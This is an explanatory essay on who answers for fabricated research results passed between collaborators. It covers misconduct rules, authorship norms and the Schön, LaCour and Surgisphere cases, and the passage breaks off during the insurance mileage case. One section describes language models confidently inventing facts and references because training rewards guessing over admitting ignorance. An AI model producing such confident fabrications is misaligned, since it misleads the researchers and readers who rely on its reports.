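# Responsibility for fabricated results passed along by trusted collaborators, human and AI

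## What does it mean to rely on a collaborator's result?

A typical research paper combines measurements, calculations and text from several people, each of whom accepts some of the others' work without repeating it. The groups have also grown. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* (Helgesson and Eriksson, 2017) cites one count in which the average number of authors on a paper in *The Lancet* tripled between the 1950s and 2001, and another in which *Nature* had four times as many authors in 2007 as in 1950. When one contributor makes something up, honest colleagues can unknowingly publish it, and universities, journals and courts then have to decide what those colleagues should answer for. The same problem arises when the contributor is an AI system, such as a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text of its own).

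### A chain with three links

In a hypothetical laboratory, a technician measures a protein in blood samples from sixty mice, half of which received a drug, and types the sixty concentrations into a spreadsheet. A postdoctoral researcher turns the spreadsheet into two averages, a statistical test and a graph. The professor who designed the study writes the paper around the graph. Suppose eight samples thawed over a weekend before anyone measured them, and the technician, who does not want to admit it, types in eight believable numbers.

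The technician has the tubes, the notebook and the instrument's output files, and is the only one of the three who knows that eight of the sixty numbers were invented. The postdoc has only the column of numbers. A careful postdoc can look for repeated values, impossible concentrations or a suspiciously narrow spread, but eight invented values that resemble the fifty-two real ones will pass all of these tests. The professor knows the field best and can judge whether an effect of that size makes sense, but has only a graph that doesn't show the individual mice.

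People later in the chain can also hide things from those earlier in it. If the postdoc quietly drops four untreated mice whose values spoil the comparison, the technician could spot the omission at once from the number of animals, but only after seeing the finished paper.

Inventing the eight numbers is fabrication. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) research misconduct rule (Federal Register, 2024) defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Dropping the four mice is falsification, which under the same rule means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misstates the research. More broadly, fabrication also includes making up sources, such as citing an article that nobody wrote. People also say that AI systems fabricate, without implying any intent to deceive.

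The technician, postdoc and professor form a chain, the sequence of people and systems a result passes through from its origin to publication or use. Each person, team or AI system in a chain is a link. The originator is the link where the fabricated content first appears, in this case the technician.

Verifying a claim means checking it against something other than the word of whoever supplied it. A postdoc who asks the technician whether the numbers are right, and hears that they are, has verified nothing. The postdoc could verify them by matching the spreadsheet to the instrument's output files or by rerunning some of the stored samples. A check can also verify one claim but not another. If the professor asks a second analyst to recompute the averages from the spreadsheet, this verifies the postdoc's arithmetic but not the eight numbers, since both analysts start from the same file.

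Most verification depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of data or text came from and who has handled it. For the mouse study, that record would be the freezer log, the notebook, the time-stamped instrument files and the saved versions of the spreadsheet. If the laboratory had deleted the instrument files, the postdoc would have nothing to match the numbers against. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) therefore states in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* that investigators should keep the primary data and analytic procedures behind published results for at least ten years.

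### What authors, guarantors and reviewers take on

A name on a paper brings credit, and it also brings obligations. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who meets four conditions:

- a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically
- approving the final version
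- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, in the sense of ensuring that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

A technician who only ran the samples meets the first condition at most. The committee recommends thanking such a person in the acknowledgments, although it also wants everyone who meets the first condition to have the chance to meet the others. The person who fabricated a result might therefore not be an author, and all the authors might be innocent of the fabrication.

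The committee also expects authors to know which coauthor is responsible for which part, and to have "confidence in the integrity of the contributions of their co-authors". It does not specify how much checking that confidence requires, and bodies that write such guidelines disagree about this. In January 2026, ICMJE added a section on authors' access to data to its *Clinical Trials* (ICMJE, 2026). All authors should be able to review the data supporting the results, and where academic and nonacademic institutions collaborate, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data. The other authors have a right to look at the data, but not a duty to. The professor in the example already had such access and could have opened the spreadsheet at any time during the project.

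Some journals ask one named author, the guarantor, to answer for the integrity of the whole paper. Helgesson and Eriksson report that the medical journal *BMJ* requires the guarantor to accept full responsibility for the work or the conduct of the study, to have had access to the data and to have controlled the decision to publish. In the mouse study, the guarantor would naturally be the professor. The corresponding author has a more clerical role, dealing with the journal during submission and responding to questions after publication.

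Peer reviewers, the outside experts whom a journal asks to assess a manuscript, are usually even further removed from the samples than the professor is. Under the *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017) from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, reviewers should read the manuscript and any supplementary data files thoroughly, and should find out before they start whether the journal expects them to review the raw data. A reviewer may therefore not have looked at the raw data. Reviewers who suspect misconduct should tell the editor and should not investigate alone. The ICMJE notes that some editors want an independent biostatistician to analyse trial data before they accept a paper, while others only ask authors to state whether the data are available.

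Reviewers have historically concentrated on the importance of the question, the methods, the risk of bias and the quality of the writing, according to *Trustworthiness assessment of published clinical trials*. They largely neglected fraud because they lacked awareness, tools and training. *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* records that editors and publishers are among the main doubters of peer review's ability to detect fraudulent research. Fraud is hard to detect partly because a fabricated manuscript can be a good manuscript. In *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data*, the editors of *EXCLI Journal* describe suspect submissions with a clear and relevant research question and internally consistent figures. They also worry that honest authors will take a request for the underlying data as a sign of distrust. Reviewers of the mouse paper would ask whether sixty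 animals are enough and whether the statistical test suits the design, but neither question would lead them to check the freezer.

### Senses of responsibility

The question "Who is responsible for the eight numbers?" has several correct answers because "responsible" has several meanings. The research ethicists Helgesson and Eriksson distinguish task, causal and moral responsibility.

Task responsibility is having a job to do. The technician's job was to measure the samples, the postdoc's was to analyse the numbers, and the professor's was to plan the study and make sure its parts fitted together. Unless someone assigned the job of comparing the spreadsheet with the instrument files, it may have been nobody's, and each of the three may have assumed that another was doing it.

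A person is causally responsible for something if they played a part in bringing it about. All three are causally responsible here, because the technician typed the numbers, and the numbers would not have been published without the postdoc's graph and the professor's text. Causal responsibility alone carries no blame, so establishing it settles little in disputes about coauthors.

To be morally responsible, or blameworthy, is to deserve blame for what one did or failed to do. The technician plainly deserves it. Helgesson and Eriksson would blame coauthors for the misconduct only if they took part in it, encouraged it, or knew of or suspected it and did not take appropriate action. On this view, the postdoc and the professor are blameless as the story stands. Suppose instead that the postdoc knew the instrument needs two days for sixty samples and received all sixty values after one day. Helgesson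 and Eriksson list output out of proportion to the time available as a sign that calls for action, and a postdoc who suspected something and kept quiet would share the blame.

Task responsibility can affect blameworthiness. Helgesson and Eriksson propose that research groups and universities specify in advance which tasks go with which role, so that these tasks can serve as a basis for moral responsibility. If the professor had explicitly agreed to inspect the raw data and then skipped it, the professor would deserve blame for breaking that agreement, which is a different and smaller fault than inventing data.

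Helgesson and Eriksson also distinguish being responsible from being held responsible. Deciding who is responsible, in the sense of being at fault, takes moral argument. Convention, contract or law can determine who will be held responsible, as when strict liability makes a person pay for damage that wasn't their fault. Accountability is a form of being held responsible, in which a person must answer for an outcome and bear its consequences, whether or not they are to blame. As guarantor, the professor would have to answer the journal's questions, correct or retract the paper and explain matters to the funder, even if the professor had done nothing wrong.

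### How a misconduct inquiry runs

In a misconduct inquiry, an institution, agency or court formally examines whether someone fabricated, falsified or plagiarised research, and who did it. In the United States, the HHS rule sets out the process for biomedical and behavioural research supported by the Public Health Service, a group of HHS agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. The university or institute carries out most of the process, and the department's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees it. In the rule, "inquiry" refers only to one early stage of the process.

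*Subpart C—Responsibilities of Institutions*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the stages. After an allegation, an official of the institution assesses whether it fits the definition of misconduct, whether the rule applies, and whether the allegation is credible and specific enough for evidence to be found. If so, the institution secures the records, which in the mouse study would mean the notebook, the instrument files and the spreadsheet. It then holds an inquiry, an initial review of the evidence that should normally take no more than 90 days. The inquiry can lead to an investigation but cannot end in a finding of misconduct. The institution has 180 days to complete an investigation unless ORI grants more. It must examine all the relevant records and interview the complainant, each respondent (an accused person) and other people with relevant information.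 It must also consider whether additional researchers were responsible. Respondents have 30 days to comment on a draft report, and a senior official then decides in writing whether misconduct occurred and who committed it.

The file then goes to ORI. Under eCFR's *Subpart D—Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, the office can close the case, settle it or make its own finding, which it sends to the respondent in a charge letter. The consequences can include a reprimand, the retraction of a paper, supervision requirements and the loss of a grant.

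eCFR's *Subpart A—General* sets three requirements for a finding of misconduct. The conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the research community. The person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly (recklessness is, roughly, indifference to a known risk). The institution or HHS must prove that the allegation is more likely true than not. Honest error is not misconduct.

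All of this is meant to determine who committed misconduct. If both the technician and the postdoc were suspected, the institution would have to write a separate investigation report on each, as the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Respondents* (2026) confirms. If investigators recommend a finding of misconduct, their report must identify the person, the type of misconduct and the person's state of mind. It does not have to include who could have caught the fabrication earlier or which checks the group had agreed on. There would most likely be no finding against a postdoc who trusted the spreadsheet, or against the professor.

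Either of them may still have done too little. Whether someone should have checked is a question about task responsibility, which institutions can pursue separately. Under the rule, they may keep standards of conduct that differ from the federal definition of misconduct, and the absence of an ORI finding does not overturn their decisions under those standards. A university could therefore discipline the professor for poor supervision even if the only misconduct finding was against the technician.

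### How language models come to invent content

A language model can produce false statements without anything resembling the technician's decision. Developers first fit the model to a large body of text (pretraining), then refine it (post-training). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved that pretraining leads to errors even when the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. Post-training could in principle replace these answers with "I don't know". But most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so developers who optimise for test scores end up with models that guess. Human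 raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a plausible invention can receive more reward in training than an honest expression of doubt, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains.

A fabricated title, date or reference looks real because its form is regular and easy to learn, even when the particular fact is not. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three well-known chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a believable computer science title with a university and a year, and every title and year was wrong.

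Invented references are harder to explain than invented birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false statements about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training text, such as references to articles and books. Fake references must therefore be caused at least partly by something else, and they are not inevitable. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a mechanism that could apply to results as well as sources, in which an association that is frequent in the training text can override the evidence in the user's request. A model summarising the mouse spreadsheet could report the effect that drugs of that type usually have instead of the effect in the data, and word it just as confidently. The medical editors' guidance, ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence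 in Publishing*, makes humans responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with the help of AI.

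## What did the Schön inquiry at Bell Labs ask of his coauthors?

In September 2002 Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies, fired the German physicist Jan Hendrik Schön after a committee found that he had fabricated and falsified results in papers he wrote with some of the laboratory's most respected scientists. The committee also asked whether those coauthors had done enough to make sure the results were sound. A misconduct inquiry does not have to ask this, and the committee found very little in writing to judge the coauthors by.

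### Who did what

Schön worked on organic (carbon-based) materials. He reported that he could turn crystals of these materials into superconductors, which conduct electricity with no resistance, or into lasers and transistors. He said he did this by applying a strong electric field through a thin insulating layer of aluminium oxide.

Christian Kloc grew very pure crystals, which Schön made into devices that he then measured. Schön deposited the insulating layers on a machine at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he had done his doctorate, and with a few exceptions he also wrote the papers. Bertram Batlogg led the research group and signed many of the papers as senior author. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) found in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* that, apart from the starting materials and some minor exceptions, Schön had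 done all the device making, measurement and data processing alone. No coauthor or other colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results.

Schön both entered and analysed the data, whereas different people did these jobs in the mouse study, so nobody else handled his data between the instrument and the manuscript. Readers of the papers could not have known this. Fischer (2024), in *Fakethrough*, a history thesis on the affair, points out that the papers used phrases such as "we report" and rarely specified who had done which work.

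Schön also published unusually fast. In 2001 he produced a paper every eight days on average, the kind of output Helgesson and Eriksson treat as a warning sign. Other laboratories could not reproduce his results, but this proved little because results in the field depend heavily on the individual sample and the skill of whoever prepared it. Bell Labs' managers heard of problems with Schön's work in the autumn of 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. They set up the committee only after physicists inside and outside the company noticed in the spring of 2002 that graphs in different papers looked suspiciously alike.

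### How the committee investigated

Malcolm Beasley, a physicist at Stanford, chaired the five-member committee. One member worked at Bell Labs and another at a company spun off from Lucent. Goodstein (2002), in *In the matter of J Hendrik Schön*, found it amazing that Bell Labs, which took no federal research money, had no policy for handling misconduct. The committee borrowed the federal government's policy, including its standard of proof.

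By 20 June 2002, when the committee stopped adding allegations, it had received complaints about 25 papers with 20 coauthors. It chose 24 allegations to examine in detail. It sent questionnaires to all the coauthors and interviewed Schön and his three principal coauthors, Batlogg, Kloc and Zhenan Bao.

Schön had deleted almost all of his raw data, reportedly because his old computer was short of memory, so the committee had little to compare the published graphs with. He had not kept proper laboratory records either. No working devices survived, and the equipment no longer gave the remarkable results that had made the key experiments possible. However, the committee had electronic drafts of many of the papers, and the graphs in these drafts still contained the processed numbers that Schön had plotted.

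The clearest case involved polythiophene, an organic polymer. In a 2001 paper in *Nature*, Schön and five coauthors reported that it became superconducting when its surface held enough electric charge. Their graph plotted resistance against temperature at four charge densities, with superconductivity appearing at the highest, 2.6 × 10¹⁴ charges per square centimetre. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reproduced the committee's test. The committee divided all the numbers for the second-highest density, 4.9 × 10¹³, by 3.96. The results matched the curve for the highest density except at one point below the temperature where superconductivity set in.

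A physicist would expect the second curve to be lower, because resistance falls as charge density rises. But two separate measurements each have their own random scatter, so one should not be an exact multiple of the other. Either someone had multiplied one curve to make the other, or both came from a common source. Schön accepted that the data were invalid but could not explain how they had arisen. The committee called this a clear case of misconduct. Anyone with the draft file could have run the same test by dividing one curve by the other, though it is hard to see why they would have unless they already suspected something.

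In a paper on carbon-60, a molecule of sixty carbon atoms, Schön had also replaced part of the data with a mathematical function. "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better," he told the committee. In a preprint about his insulating films, he reported results so precise that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements. Physicists who wanted to make similar films had studied that preprint intensely.

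The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations. It found six others troubling but lacked compelling evidence of misconduct, and the remaining two had no clear connection to a publication. It concluded that Schön had acted intentionally or recklessly, and without any coauthor's knowledge. Schön admitted mistakes but denied wanting to mislead anyone, and he maintained that he had observed the effects he reported.

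### Finding a standard for coauthors

The committee cleared every coauthor of misconduct and found no evidence that any of them had departed from the accepted laboratory practices of their fields. It separately considered whether they had met their professional responsibility to ensure that the data and claims were valid, and reported that "no clear, widely accepted standards of behavior exist" for that responsibility.

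According to Fischer, the committee could not find an authoritative, comprehensive document on coauthors' responsibilities from any American national body. It did find a rule from the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, the main German research funder, that authors are always jointly responsible for what they publish, but it rejected this rule. William Brinkman, then president of the American Physical Society (APS) and a former Bell Labs executive, agreed that the German rule was unworkable, because some authors contribute only one specific thing, such as a crystal.

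Brinkman quoted some American guidance, the National Academy of Sciences booklet *On Being a Scientist*, under which all authors share responsibility for the whole paper unless they explicitly divide it in a footnote or in the text. Under that rule, all five of Schön's coauthors on the polythiophene paper would have been responsible for the two curves. But almost nobody wrote such footnotes, Brinkman told Physics Today (*New APS Ethics Guidelines Address Research Misconduct and Professional Responsibilities*, 2003). The committee was therefore right that no standard was widely accepted, even though the Academy had published one.

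The inquiry adopted a minimal set of working principles. They center on balancing the trust that any collaboration needs with researchers' responsibility for the truth of results that carry their names. Coauthors implicitly endorse a paper by signing it, but not every coauthor is responsible for all of it. How much each is responsible for depends on their expertise, seniority and level of participation.

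In November 2002 the APS adopted guidelines that spell out a similar position. APS's *Supplementary Guidelines on Responsibilities of Coauthors and Collaborators* (2002) include language from the committee's report, although the society did not mark which sentences it had borrowed. The main provisions are:

- All coauthors share some degree of responsibility for the paper.
- Some coauthors are responsible for the entire paper as an accurate and verifiable report. Examples are those who answer for the integrity of the critical data, carry out the analysis, write the manuscript, present the major findings at conferences or provide scientific leadership for junior colleagues.
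- Coauthors who make a specific, limited contribution are responsible for that contribution, but may have only limited responsibility for other results.
- Every collaboration should have an appropriate process for ensuring that its results are accurate, and all coauthors should know about it.

Under these provisions, Kloc would have had limited responsibility at Bell Labs and Schön would have been responsible for everything. This is a weakness of tying responsibility to the data, the analysis and the writing, since one person can do all three and may be the fabricator. The provision about leading junior colleagues most clearly makes someone else responsible, and at Bell Labs that would have been Batlogg.

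The committee concluded that the coauthors had "in the main" met their responsibilities. Questions remained in one case, but the committee felt unqualified to resolve them without a broader consensus on collaborators' responsibilities.

### Should Batlogg have checked more?

The committee left Batlogg's case unresolved. Farrar (2002), in *Co-authors should play greater role in ensuring validity of research*, quotes the committee asking whether he "took a sufficiently critical stance" before anyone brought him explicit doubts. The committee accepted that he acted appropriately once they did. But it wondered whether he should have insisted on an exceptional degree of validation, since he must have known how much attention such extraordinary results would attract.

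Batlogg replied in a letter appended to the report that he had asked Schön probing questions and received satisfactory answers. Within weeks he conceded to Farrar that he had placed too much trust in a highly talented collaborator and had "scrutinised him inadequately". In an email to reporters he wrote that he had asked for additional data and experimental details at the time, but that these requests had not been enough. He promised more stringent checks in future, but insisted that trust in colleagues must remain a foundation of research.

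On this account, Batlogg questioned the work but did not verify it. The answers came from Schön, and so presumably did the additional data.

Some physicists thought Batlogg should obviously have done more. John Singleton of Oxford University told Farrar that if a postdoc of his had produced such novel results, he would have been in the laboratory that night doing the experiments too. Arthur Hebard of the University of Florida found it hard to understand why Batlogg never went to Konstanz to watch. APS reported that George Trilling, a former APS president, told a panel on ethics in 2003 that "Extraordinary results demand extra ordinary supporting evidence". He thought the burden of proof was much greater for an unexpected or major discovery than for a routine measurement.

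One reason to accept this principle is that a surprising result is more likely to be wrong than an expected one, whether through fraud or honest error. Another is that a celebrated result does more damage if it is wrong, because more people build on it. Fischer describes one such person, Claire Colin, who spent two years in Paris trying to reproduce and extend Schön's claims and could not use those years on her CV.

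Goodstein, by contrast, argued that scientists collaborate because they have different skills, and that collaborations will fall apart if scientists must look over each other's shoulders. Still, he felt uneasy that so many collaborators had suspected nothing. His argument is a good one against constant supervision, but a weaker one against occasionally checking a spectacular claim. Batlogg could have gone to Konstanz once, or asked another member of the group to measure one of the devices. But Schön reported spectacular results so often that checking each of them would have become a regular job.

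It is also uncertain what a visit would have achieved. If a device had failed in front of Batlogg, Schön could have blamed the sample, a reasonable explanation in this field. Asking to see the original data files would probably have worked better, because Schön would have had to produce them or admit that he had deleted them. Missing files would not have proved fraud (Bell Labs' managers had already mistaken the problems for poor record-keeping), but they would have been a good reason to delay a paper until someone had repeated the measurement.

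Another physics inquiry that year rebuked coauthors more sharply. Victor Ninov had fabricated data behind the claimed discovery of element 118 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and the investigating committee criticised his coauthors as well. Trilling, who sat on that committee, found it incredible that nobody had looked at the raw data for the claimed events before publication. A few people criticised Beasley's committee for being less direct with Schön's senior coauthors. Beasley answered that coauthors must be accountable, but that no easy checklist would fit every case because practices differ so much between fields. A paper in high-energy physics, for example, may have 500 authors.

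### The crystal grower and the referees

Kloc's position was different from Batlogg's. He told Physics Today that he probably trusted Schön too much, but that he needed "a certain amount of trust" to do his work at all, because he sent crystals to groups around the world and could not be present for every measurement. He had watched Schön measuring and working long hours, which may have made the deception easier to believe but did not verify the particular numbers in a graph.

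Kloc has some support from Brinkman, who thought that some coauthors, such as those who supply crystals, might not be responsible for a paper's full content, but that there must always be a senior author who is. The argument against excusing Kloc is that he was one of the three principal coauthors and shared the credit for the discoveries, not just for the crystals. According to the National Academy's booklet, an author who takes credit for a paper must also bear responsibility for it. A supplier who does not want that responsibility could ask for an acknowledgment instead of authorship, though this would do their career some harm.

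Referees had even less information. Donald Levy, editor of the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, told Physics Today that they should not have been expected to catch the fraud. He argued that referees have to assume good faith, because once they admit the possibility of fraud it becomes "nearly impossible to evaluate the paper". Marc Brodsky, head of the American Institute of Physics, added that their main tasks are to check that the reported phenomena are physically reasonable and that the paper contains enough detail for others to question it.

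Trilling thought referees could and should help enforce his principle about extraordinary evidence. This is compatible with Levy's view, because a referee can ask for a second device or an independent measurement without accusing anyone. The possibility of an honest mistake would justify the same request. *Behind the Themes and Between the Lines*, an editorial in the materials science journal *MRS Bulletin*, similarly describes coauthors as the first line of defence and says each later layer of review should add some quality of its own instead of acting as a rubber stamp.

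### What changed afterwards

The coauthors still had to deal with the papers. Bell Labs wrote to the eight journals and left it to the individual authors to retract. An editorial in *Science* warned that clearing the coauthors of misconduct "does not settle the matter", and explained that the journal required every author to agree to a retraction, which in principle gave Schön a veto. *Nature* took a different approach to two papers that the committee had not examined. Fischer recounts that it asked all the authors to consider their position and retracted both papers after everyone except Schön had withdrawn support for the conclusions.

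Bell Labs adopted a new policy on record-keeping and publication. Researchers must strike out changes in their computer files, so that earlier entries remain visible, and must archive the files. They must also post every manuscript on an internal server for colleagues to comment on before publication. The company issued a statement on research ethics and new guidelines for documenting inventions. John Rowell, a former Bell Labs director, recalled that internal review there had once been far more stringent than at universities, and suspected that people had forgotten or abandoned some of the old procedures.

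Archived files would have given Schön's coauthors, and later the committee, something to compare the graphs with. The server might have helped someone notice the same curve in two manuscripts. It would have been less useful for catching a plausible curve that Schön had invented and used only once, because colleagues commenting on a manuscript still start from the author's graph.

James Tsang, who chaired the panel responsible for the new guidelines, said the APS had last written ethics guidelines in 1991, with single-author papers in mind. The society's council had what Brinkman called a "great debate" about junior scientists. Most people thought an undergraduate who contributes a significant piece of research should be a coauthor but should not have to answer for the whole paper. Tsang said that not every author needs a copy of all the data, but that it is bad practice for each to know only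 their own result.

Besides the provisions on coauthors, the new guidelines require collaborations to have a process for archiving and verifying the research record. The society did not specify what verification should involve or who in a collaboration should do it. A group could therefore believe it was complying if its members had all agreed to ask the person who took the measurements. APS (2003) reported that the council also set up a task force on ethics education and urged all research institutions, whatever their source of funding, to adopt misconduct policies.

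## How do fabricated data get past coauthors who never hold the originals?

In four cases since the Schön affair, people signed or publicly praised a result without seeing the original survey responses, hospital files, odometer readings or internal company research data. Some asked good questions first, but the answers mostly came from whoever had supplied the data, as happened when Batlogg questioned Schön at Bell Labs.

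### LaCour and Green's canvassing study

In December 2014 *Science* published an experiment by Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Donald Green, a Columbia University professor and a leading authority on field experiments. They reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser at the front door made voters feel warmer towards gay people, and that the effect lasted more than a year. LaCour was in charge of measuring those feelings. He said that a survey firm had recruited 11,948 voters and that they had answered questions online before the visits and several times afterwards.

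The canvassing was real. Canvassers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center knocked on doors, and at some households they talked about recycling to give LaCour a comparison group. *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) describes how Dave Fleischer, who ran the canvassing, watched survey answers apparently arrive in real time on LaCour's laptop.

Green worked only with data files that LaCour had already cleaned. He asked Alex Coppock, a graduate student at Columbia, to help analyse them, and Coppock gave the computer code "a thorough look" and praised it. Coppock told Bartlett that the paper got more vetting than most because the results were so remarkable that Green wanted to be sure of them. But like the second analyst in the mouse study, Green and Coppock could verify what LaCour had done with the numbers but not whether any voter had supplied them.

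Green did not go further because he had no approval for the study from Columbia's ethics board, so he took care not to analyse any primary data. He also worried that asking for a junior colleague's data might look like "boxing him out" of his own project, as he explained in The Aquila Report's *Doubts about study of gay canvassers rattles the field*. He repeatedly asked LaCour to deposit the data in a protected archive at the University of Michigan, where others could examine them later if necessary, but LaCour did not. Green never asked who was paying for the study. LaCour had claimed $793,000 in research grants, and later admitted there were none.

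The reviewers at *Science* also believed LaCour when he reported that 12% of the voters he invited had joined the survey, which is a high rate. According to the journal's editor, Marcia McNutt, they found it credible because he also reported paying the participants. LaCour's lawyer later told her that he had only offered them a chance to win an iPad.

LaCour also had several senior researchers around him at UCLA, and Bartlett suggests each may have assumed another was guiding the work. David Sears, a UCLA professor, signed the ethics application but had no supervisory role and could not remember signing it.

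Two graduate students at Berkeley, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, exposed the problem because they wanted to run a similar study. In 2013 Broockman had worked out that surveying 10,000 respondents at about $100 each would cost a million dollars, and most of the polling firms he approached said they couldn't do it. When he saw LaCour's data in late 2014, the data looked too orderly to him. Friends and advisers mostly told him to keep quiet, since junior researchers gain little by challenging others' work. In May 2015 he and Kalla wrote to 13,878 voters in Miami, and after a week only about 100 had signed up. They contacted the firm LaCour had supposedly used to ask how it had done so much better. The firm had never heard of the project or of the employee they asked for, and said it could not have done much of the recruiting LaCour described.

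Any of LaCour's partners could have made that call earlier, without statistics or raw data. The statistical evidence came over the next two days. In *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) concentrated on the "feeling thermometer", a question on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. They compared the answers from LaCour's first round with those from a 2012 national survey that he had access to. The share of people answering at or below any given score never differed by more than 0.9 percentage points between the two. Against surveys from other sources, the largest gap was between 17 and 28 points. Even the Californians within the 2012 survey differed from LaCour's supposed Los Angeles voters by 6 points.

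The later rounds looked like the first round with random noise added. People who answer such questions like round numbers, and 231 of 1,203 people in one comparison group chose exactly 50 in the first round. Only 34 of 1,039 did in the second. The number answering exactly 0 rose from 1 to 38, as it would if the noise had pushed low scores below zero and someone had reset them to 0. Broockman and colleagues then took the 2012 survey, added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 points, cut the results off at 0 and 100, and got a distribution they could not distinguish from LaCour's third round. They did not regard any single irregularity as definitive, but this procedure explained all of them.

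Green received their report on 17 May 2015 and agreed to retract the paper unless LaCour could produce evidence to the contrary. The next day LaCour's dissertation adviser, Lynn Vavreck, asked him for the raw data, which he could not provide. He told Green he had destroyed the data by accident, and later wrote that he had done so in line with university policy. Bartlett points out that the policy required him to destroy only details that identified participants. *Science* retracted the paper on 28 May, citing the false statements about payments and funding, the missing survey data and the statistical irregularities. Retraction Watch's *Science retracts troubled gay canvassing study against LaCour’s objections* (2015) records that LaCour did not agree to the retraction, and he continued to stand by the findings.

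Green told a radio interviewer that he accepted "quite a bit" of the blame. Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025) quotes a statement in which he called his failure to verify the original data in Qualtrics, the online survey tool, "a serious mistake". Anyone with access to the Qualtrics account could have seen within a few clicks whether and when the surveys went out. Green could have asked LaCour to show him that record without taking a copy of anyone's answers, which would have partly addressed both of his worries.

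### Surgisphere's hospital records

Green had a file with a row for each supposed voter, but in May 2020 two leading medical journals published COVID-19 papers based on a database that most of the authors could not examine. In *The Lancet*, Mandeep Mehra and three coauthors reported that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine was associated with more deaths among hospital patients. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a group including three of those four reported that certain blood pressure drugs did not appear to raise the risk of death.

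The data for both papers came from Surgisphere, a tiny company whose founder, the vascular surgeon Sapan Desai, was an author of both. Piller (2020) reports in *Who's to blame?* that the surgeon Amit Patel introduced Mehra, an eminent Harvard heart specialist, to Desai, who was related to Patel by marriage. The three had never written a paper together before. Desai claimed to have nearly 100,000 detailed patient records from about 700 hospitals on six continents. The chain ran from the hospitals through Surgisphere to the other authors and then to the journals, and only Surgisphere could see what, if anything, the hospitals had supplied.

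Mehra later apologised for failing "to ensure that the data source was appropriate for this use". A computer can generate 100,000 invented records about as easily as 100, whereas persuading 700 real hospitals to share confidential records would take a large organisation years. Yet the size of the database seems to have reassured people. Daniel Goldstein, a surgeon who had worked with Mehra, told Piller that with so much data it was "just hard to believe" that someone would fabricate it.

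Outside readers made that point within days. They doubted that a firm with few employees could have signed up hundreds of hospitals in dozens of countries, none of which it named. They also noticed that the *Lancet* paper reported more COVID-19 deaths in a handful of Australian hospitals than official figures showed for all of Australia by that date. Surgisphere explained that it had assigned an Asian hospital to the wrong continent, and *The Lancet* published a correction. The explanation addressed the one discrepancy that readers could check but revealed nothing more about the rest of the database. *Thank you James Watson. Thank you Peter Ellis* (2020) credits two of these critics with bringing about the retraction.

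The paper had already affected patients. The World Health Organization paused enrolment in its hydroxychloroquine trial, and *COVID-19 therapeutics* reports that France's drug regulator also suspended enrolment in French trials. Desai had asked a television reporter, "with data like this, do we even need a randomized controlled trial?"

Mehra, Patel and the fourth *Lancet* author, Frank Ruschitzka, then tried to get the data audited. The independent reviewers asked Surgisphere for the full dataset, its client contracts and the full report of an earlier audit against international standards. The company refused, saying this would violate client agreements and confidentiality requirements, according to the retraction statement reproduced in DocWire News' *Expressions of concern ACE inhibitors in COVID-19* (2020). The reviewers withdrew, and the three authors retracted the paper on 4 June, thirteen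 days after its publication. The other paper's authors also retracted it, explaining in a notice quoted by The Hospitalist that not all of them had been granted access to the raw data.

The three *Lancet* authors wrote that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources", though they had not been in a position to vouch for them before either. Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal*, told Piller, "by God you should know what the data are". The refusal did not prove that Desai had invented the records, and the retracting authors did not accuse him of it. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist, told MDedge that datasets built from public sources such as Medicare are transparent, but that it is not unusual for privately owned databases to hold proprietary data. A coauthor who heard about client agreements before publication would therefore have had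 no particular reason for alarm.

But the coauthors could have asked for much less than the database, such as the name of one hospital that would confirm it had sent records. Surgisphere's website presented NHS Scotland as a case study, but NHS Scotland told reporters that none of its hospitals had worked with the company. Piller found that no hospital had come forward to say it had worked with Surgisphere.

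### The insurance mileage data

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) that people who sign a form at the top, before filling it in, lie less than people who sign at the bottom. Two of their three studies were laboratory experiments. The third used data from a car insurer, later identified as The Hartford, which had asked customers to report their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top reported having driven about 10% more miles, which the researchers took as a sign of honesty because higher mileage can mean a higher premium.

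Here the data went from the customers to the insurer, then to Ariely, then to Mazar, who analysed them, and finally to the other three authors. Ariely was the only author who had the data before Mazar did.

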